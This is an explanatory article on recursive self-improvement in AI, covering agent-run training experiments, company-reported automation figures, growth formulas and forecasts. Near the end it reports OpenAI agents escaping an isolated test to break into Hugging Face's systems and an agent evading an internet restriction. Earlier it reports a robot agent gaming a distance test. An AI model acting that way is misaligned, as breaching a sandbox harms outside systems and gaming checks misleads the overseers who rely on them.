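| 5 | Keeps improving the methods that improve AI |

An improvement counts only if it lasts beyond a single task and successor systems inherit it, so a chatbot that corrects one of its answers is not on the scale. AlphaGo Zero would be at level 1, because people designed the whole procedure it used to improve. Hyperagents attempted part of level 5, but only for agent code. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on agents that learn physical skills, places its own system in levels 1 to 3 and does not claim level 5.

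The scale measures control, not ability, so a system could run its entire improvement process and still be bad at it. Duan and colleagues expect software engineering to move up the levels more easily than robotics or scientific discovery, but they give no dates.

### Training a model with no researcher in the loop

Shi, He and colleagues (2026), in *A-Evolve-Training*, describe an experiment at Amazon in which agents took over post-training, the stage that follows text prediction and teaches a model to do particular tasks. The model was a 30-billion-weight version of Nemotron, which the chip company Nvidia makes available to everyone. Nvidia was running a public competition to train it to solve logic puzzles. The agents worked through four rounds over several weeks, and each round went like this:

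1. Eight identical coding agents each receive a copy of a working training program that people wrote and checked. One agent runs it unchanged, to show how much the score varies by chance. The other seven each explore a different kind of change, such as a new mix of training data.
2. The agents edit the code and data, start the training, repair failures and test the resulting models.
3. Another agent compares the eight results and looks up the scores on the competition's public leaderboard.
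4. A further agent rewrites the research instructions for the next round. It has to follow a set of rules that people wrote and that it can't edit.

The system scored 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the best human entry. On 1 June 2026 this put it eighth among roughly 4,000 entries.

The agents also dealt with a misleading internal test. In later rounds, their changes raised the score on this test to a record 0.93–0.94, and the score on equation puzzles from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82, but the leaderboard score stayed between 0.84 and 0.85. The next set of instructions therefore called for changes that might lower the internal score but raise the leaderboard score.

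Shi and colleagues consider this a discovery because the system changed what it counted as evidence. It's impressive that no person had to step in. However, people had anticipated the problem, since they had already written fixed rules requiring the agent to trust the leaderboard and watch the gap between the two scores. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, also note that the system used the public leaderboard inside its loop. The 0.86 is therefore a score on a measure the agents had used to guide their work, and a test they hadn't used might have given a lower one.

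People had also designed the research process. An earlier version had separate agents for data, training and testing, like a human team, but it failed because errors built up as the agents passed unfinished work to one another. The designers replaced them with the eight general agents. Each round started from the same base model and training program, and only the research instructions and a record of findings carried over. The loop produced better models, but none of them went on to do research, so the models running the research did not improve.

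A-EVO Lab's *Autonomous research at frontier scale* acknowledges that the result comes from a single base model. The system also trained versions with 120 and 550 billion weights, but there were no human entries to compare them with, so those runs show only that the process works at those sizes.

ASI-Evolve, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, searches for better training data, network designs and learning algorithms. New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* reports that ASI-Evolve's changes to one part of a language model raised a test score by 0.97 points, compared with 0.34 for a human design. The article calls this nearly three times faster, but the figures measure the size of the gain, not its speed. Xu Weixian, one of the researchers, said that people always proposed the purpose and core ideas of an experiment.

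### What Anthropic and OpenAI report about themselves

Public experiments are small compared with what happens inside the largest AI companies, which release only some of their measurements. All the figures in this table come from the companies that make the models:

| Measurement | Earlier value | Later value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
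| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | 2024 level | About eight times as many, second quarter of 2026 |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
| Daily spending on coding agents by a median OpenAI researcher | Near $0, February 2026 | About $600, late August 2026 |

Merged code is code that a company has accepted into its software. Its volume is a poor measure of research, since a researcher may write 1,000 lines for an experiment that fails and change one line for one that works. The OpenAI figure comes from a chart that Willison (2026) reproduces on his blog. It measures how much OpenAI's researchers use agents, and high spending doesn't guarantee good results.

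The share of work that Claude leads is a more relevant measure. Anthropic counts work as led by Claude when it reaches a level called AL4, at which people still supervise. Anthropic used its own Claude models to judge how much of the work Claude had done.

Even if the 26% is right, its effect on speed could be modest. If that share represents 26% of the working time, and Claude finished it instantly while everything else took as long as before, the whole job would take 74% of the original time, making it about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with the work it doesn't lead, but people remain the slowest part of much of it. This fits another Anthropic finding, that its pace of progress had not shown a sustained doubling.

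On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can work under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By OpenAI's own measurements, a person still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. The word "intern" fits in that the system needs supervision, but a human intern also learns from the job and may become a senior researcher.

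*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several estimates of how much AI speeds up technical work. Anthropic's staff reported working about four times as fast with Claude Mythos Preview, while technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times. Self-reports like these can be badly wrong. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

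Anthropic also compared Claude with its researchers at choosing what to do next in a research project. Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. This matters because people often expect AI to be bad at choosing research directions, although choosing the next step in an existing project is easier than choosing the project.

### What outsiders found

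In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on harder questions. They gave agents the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors then graded the results.

The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, and authors may undervalue an approach that differs from their own. Companies have also released stronger models since the test in July. Still, the test is much closer to real research than a programming benchmark is, because the agents had no score to improve.

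Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, looking for evidence that such systems get better at improving. Only 22% of the studies had run the whole self-improvement loop more than once and tested the results properly. Twenty-six claimed to have improved the procedure that makes improvements, but only four compared the earlier and later procedures from the same starting point with the same resources.

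One team did run such a comparison with a research agent called AIDE². It ran the improvement process three times with the agent that the system had discovered and three times with an agent that people had engineered. The two finished at 0.780 and 0.782, and the team called the result inconclusive. Chen and colleagues' audit shows only that most studies haven't checked whether their systems get better at improving, not that the other systems fail to.

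In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, the computer scientist Peter Bentley raises the problems of hardware and real-world testing. Software can't turn itself into a faster chip, because somebody has to manufacture the chip. A system meant for the physical world also has to be tested there, and those tests can run only as fast as the physical events involved.

Chen and colleagues describe a robotics project in which agents proposed changes to a robot's skills over 123 rounds. The system accepted a change only after it passed several tests, but the robot never succeeded at the task it was meant to learn. In one test, the robot had to come within a set distance of its target, and the agent learned to stop it exactly at that distance. People had to repair the surrounding software about twice for every accepted change.

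### A formula for the speed of the loop

If AI took over all AI research, better software would do more research, but further improvements would become harder to find. Economists and forecasters often combine these two effects in a number called *r*, which is how many times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software quality means how much AI a company gets from the same chips, and cumulative research effort means all the research done so far.

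The time each doubling takes follows in three steps:

1. Doubling software quality requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>. If *r* is 0.5, this is 2<sup>2</sup>, or 4. Each doubling therefore takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much new research as the one before.
2. Suppose the number of chips stays the same, and research effort rises in step with software quality. After each doubling, AI does research twice as fast.
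3. The next doubling needs 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much research, at twice the speed, so it takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> / 2 = 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup> times as long as the last.

If the first doubling takes a year, the results are:

| *r* | Each doubling takes | Second doubling | Third doubling | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long as the last | 2 years | 4 years | 1,023 years |
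| 1 | As long as the last | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 2 | About 71% as long as the last | 8.5 months | 6 months | About 3 years and 4 months |

Each doubling is faster than the last only when *r* is above 1. Small differences in *r* around that value therefore determine whether the loop barely starts or produces ten doublings within a few years, which would make the software 1,024 times as good.

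When *r* is 2, all the later doublings together take a finite time, so the formula gives infinite software quality after about 41 months. Since that is impossible, something the formula leaves out must stop the growth before then. The formula is more useful for predicting the first few doublings than the end of the process.

### Thorstad's case for diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that improvements will probably become too hard to find for Good's predicted intelligence explosion to happen. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so later ones take more work. For example, maintaining the usual rate of progress in computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

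Thorstad adds that a system can improve only as fast as its slowest essential part, and that physics limits how far hardware can improve. In chess, weather forecasting and other fields, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in performance. He thinks the claim of an explosion needs strong evidence because it is unusual, and that its supporters have provided very little.

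He is right about the lack of evidence, but chips are a weaker example than they seem. An 18-fold increase in research is about 4.2 doublings. If the number of components on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, which gives an *r* of about 5, far above the dividing line. Yet chip research didn't accelerate without limit, because better chips didn't produce a proportional number of new researchers. AI research could be different if better AI does the work of more researchers.

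The argument about linear gains also depends on the scale used to measure them. A chess program that gains 200 Elo points a year is improving linearly on that scale, but each year's version beats the previous one about three times out of four.

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), estimate that *r* for AI software starts at about 1.2, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling takes about 89% as long as the last, so ten doublings take a little over six years if the first takes one year. The range includes values at which the feedback loop fades as well as values at which it accelerates, so the estimate doesn't refute Thorstad.

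Small experiments can show sharply diminishing returns. Chen and colleagues describe a system that improved a model for reading electrocardiograms over three rounds. The model gained 13.07 points on outside tests in the first round, 3.01 in the second and 0.38 in the third, when scores fell on three of the seven tests. We can infer little from this about a company with thousands of researchers and many kinds of improvement to try, but large early gains are not enough to predict later ones.

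### Is research already speeding itself up?

The formula assumes that research effort rises in step with software quality. Cunningham and colleagues drop this assumption and try to estimate how strongly each part of the loop affects the next. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in chips or human researchers, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, it happens if

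(return to research) × (effect of AI ability on research) × (effect of better algorithms on AI ability) > 1

The return to research plays much the same role as *r*. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Efficiency and inputs had both been tripling each year, so the result is 1.

This estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, to measure AI ability. The index's slope gives a value of about 6.5 for the effect of better algorithms, so doubling their efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The product then passes 1 if each extra point raises research effort by at least about 15%.

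Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence about this last number, so they estimated it roughly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025 that gave engineers no clear speed-up. If Anthropic's staff now work four times as fast, each point has added about 9% to their speed, because 1.09<sup>16</sup> is roughly 4. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency would increase research effort by about 48%, but self-sustaining acceleration would require it to double.

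They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain its own acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger. The fourfold speed-up is probably an overestimate, which supports their conclusion. But 9% is an average over more than a year of progress, and the latest points may have added more than the early ones.

The 15% threshold is uncertain too. One estimate they cite is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research inputs still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below their estimate of 9%. A faster rise in research inputs would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so inputs may have changed a lot. The calculation helps organise the question, but it can't rule out that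 the loop is close to the threshold.

The loop could also accelerate without producing a mature mind. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad abilities, which matter elsewhere in the economy. AI may improve quickly at optimising programs, which a computer can test, but slowly at other jobs. The narrow progress might later spread to those jobs, for example if AI discovers a way for models to learn from few examples while they work.

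### Chips, experiments and training time

AI research requires experiments as well as ideas, so a company could run a million AI models as researchers and still have too few chips to test their proposals. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, while most of the rest went to experiments and other training.

Suppose a project takes ten days, five for thinking and coding and five for experiments. Infinitely fast AI researchers would still need five days for the experiments, so the project would go only twice as fast. They could also save computing time by designing better experiments or learning more from small ones, but this works only if small models are a good guide to large ones. At the scale of *A-Evolve-Training*, each result took hours or days, while an earlier project with a far smaller model limited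 each experiment to five minutes.

Some improvements soon reach a limit. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can make it at most twice as fast. Other improvements have their full effect only in larger training runs, so a company that stopped buying chips would get less from its new ideas. With AI doing the research, progress could therefore be rapid at first in the parts AI is good at, then slow down when the remaining parts limit it.

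An improvement also speeds up research only after a delay, because the company first has to train and test a new model. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes both this delay and the growing difficulty of further progress in its model of the loop. If training and testing take four months, the delay becomes a problem by the fifth doubling in the example with an *r* of 2, because that doubling should take only three months. Better agent code avoids the delay because it works with the existing model.

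Money can relieve some of these limits. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, and the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. But power stations and data centres take time to build, and local opposition stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

### Forecasts of an AI that builds its successor

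Forecasters disagree about when all this might add up to an AI that can do AI research on its own. They also predict different things, so their dates are hard to compare directly:

| Forecaster | Made in | What would happen | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic | May 2026 | An AI able to build its own successor autonomously | 60% chance by the end of 2028 |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
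| AI Futures Project | April 2025 | An AI that programs better than the best people | March 2027, in a scenario |
| Experts surveyed for METR | August 2025 | Effective compute grows three times as fast as before | 20% chance by 2029 |
| Superforecasters in the same survey | August 2025 | The same | 8% chance by 2029 |
| Experts on a Forecasting Research Institute panel | April–May 2026 | AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

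Clark's forecast comes closest to describing a machine that could develop further without help. But it is about what an AI could do, and a company with such a system might still keep people in charge. Clark and the people who set OpenAI's target all work for companies that would benefit from building one. A target may be better evidence of a company's plans than of its chances of success.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027*. In December 2025, the group pushed back its forecast for full automation of programming by about three years, mainly because it expected AI that could do only part of the research to speed up progress less. In April 2026, it moved its dates earlier again, reversing part of the delay. Changes this large within a year show how little the forecasters can rely on any one forecasting model.

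The superforecasters are people with a good record of predicting world events. They gave an 8% chance, and the experts a 20% chance, of a large acceleration in AI progress, which might happen without an AI that works alone. The survey is also more than a year old, and AI has advanced a lot since then. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel set a much more demanding standard, an AI with most of the breadth of an adult mind apart from physical skills. An AI could pass Clark's test years before it met the panel's standard.

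*RSI Is the New AGI* summarises three possible futures that Anthropic has described. In one, AI remains less capable than the best human engineers, and in another, it becomes able to improve itself. Anthropic considers the third most likely, in which AI keeps speeding up software engineering while people stay in control of research and development.

### Pauses in 2026

People can also slow the loop deliberately. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be in an isolated test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped using some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

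OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access. It paused other training of its most capable models, and their use with tools, until it was confident that it had better safeguards. It also shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. A two-week pause is only about 4% of a year, so it barely affects a forecast for 2028, but a pause with no fixed end could affect it much more.

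Competition makes long pauses difficult. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its rivals. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate its pace, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed, but President Trump said the United States would not slow down. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, treats the decision as a game in which two parties each choose whether to start recursive self-improvement. He argues that researchers don't yet have a clear framework for predicting what would happen if either party started it.
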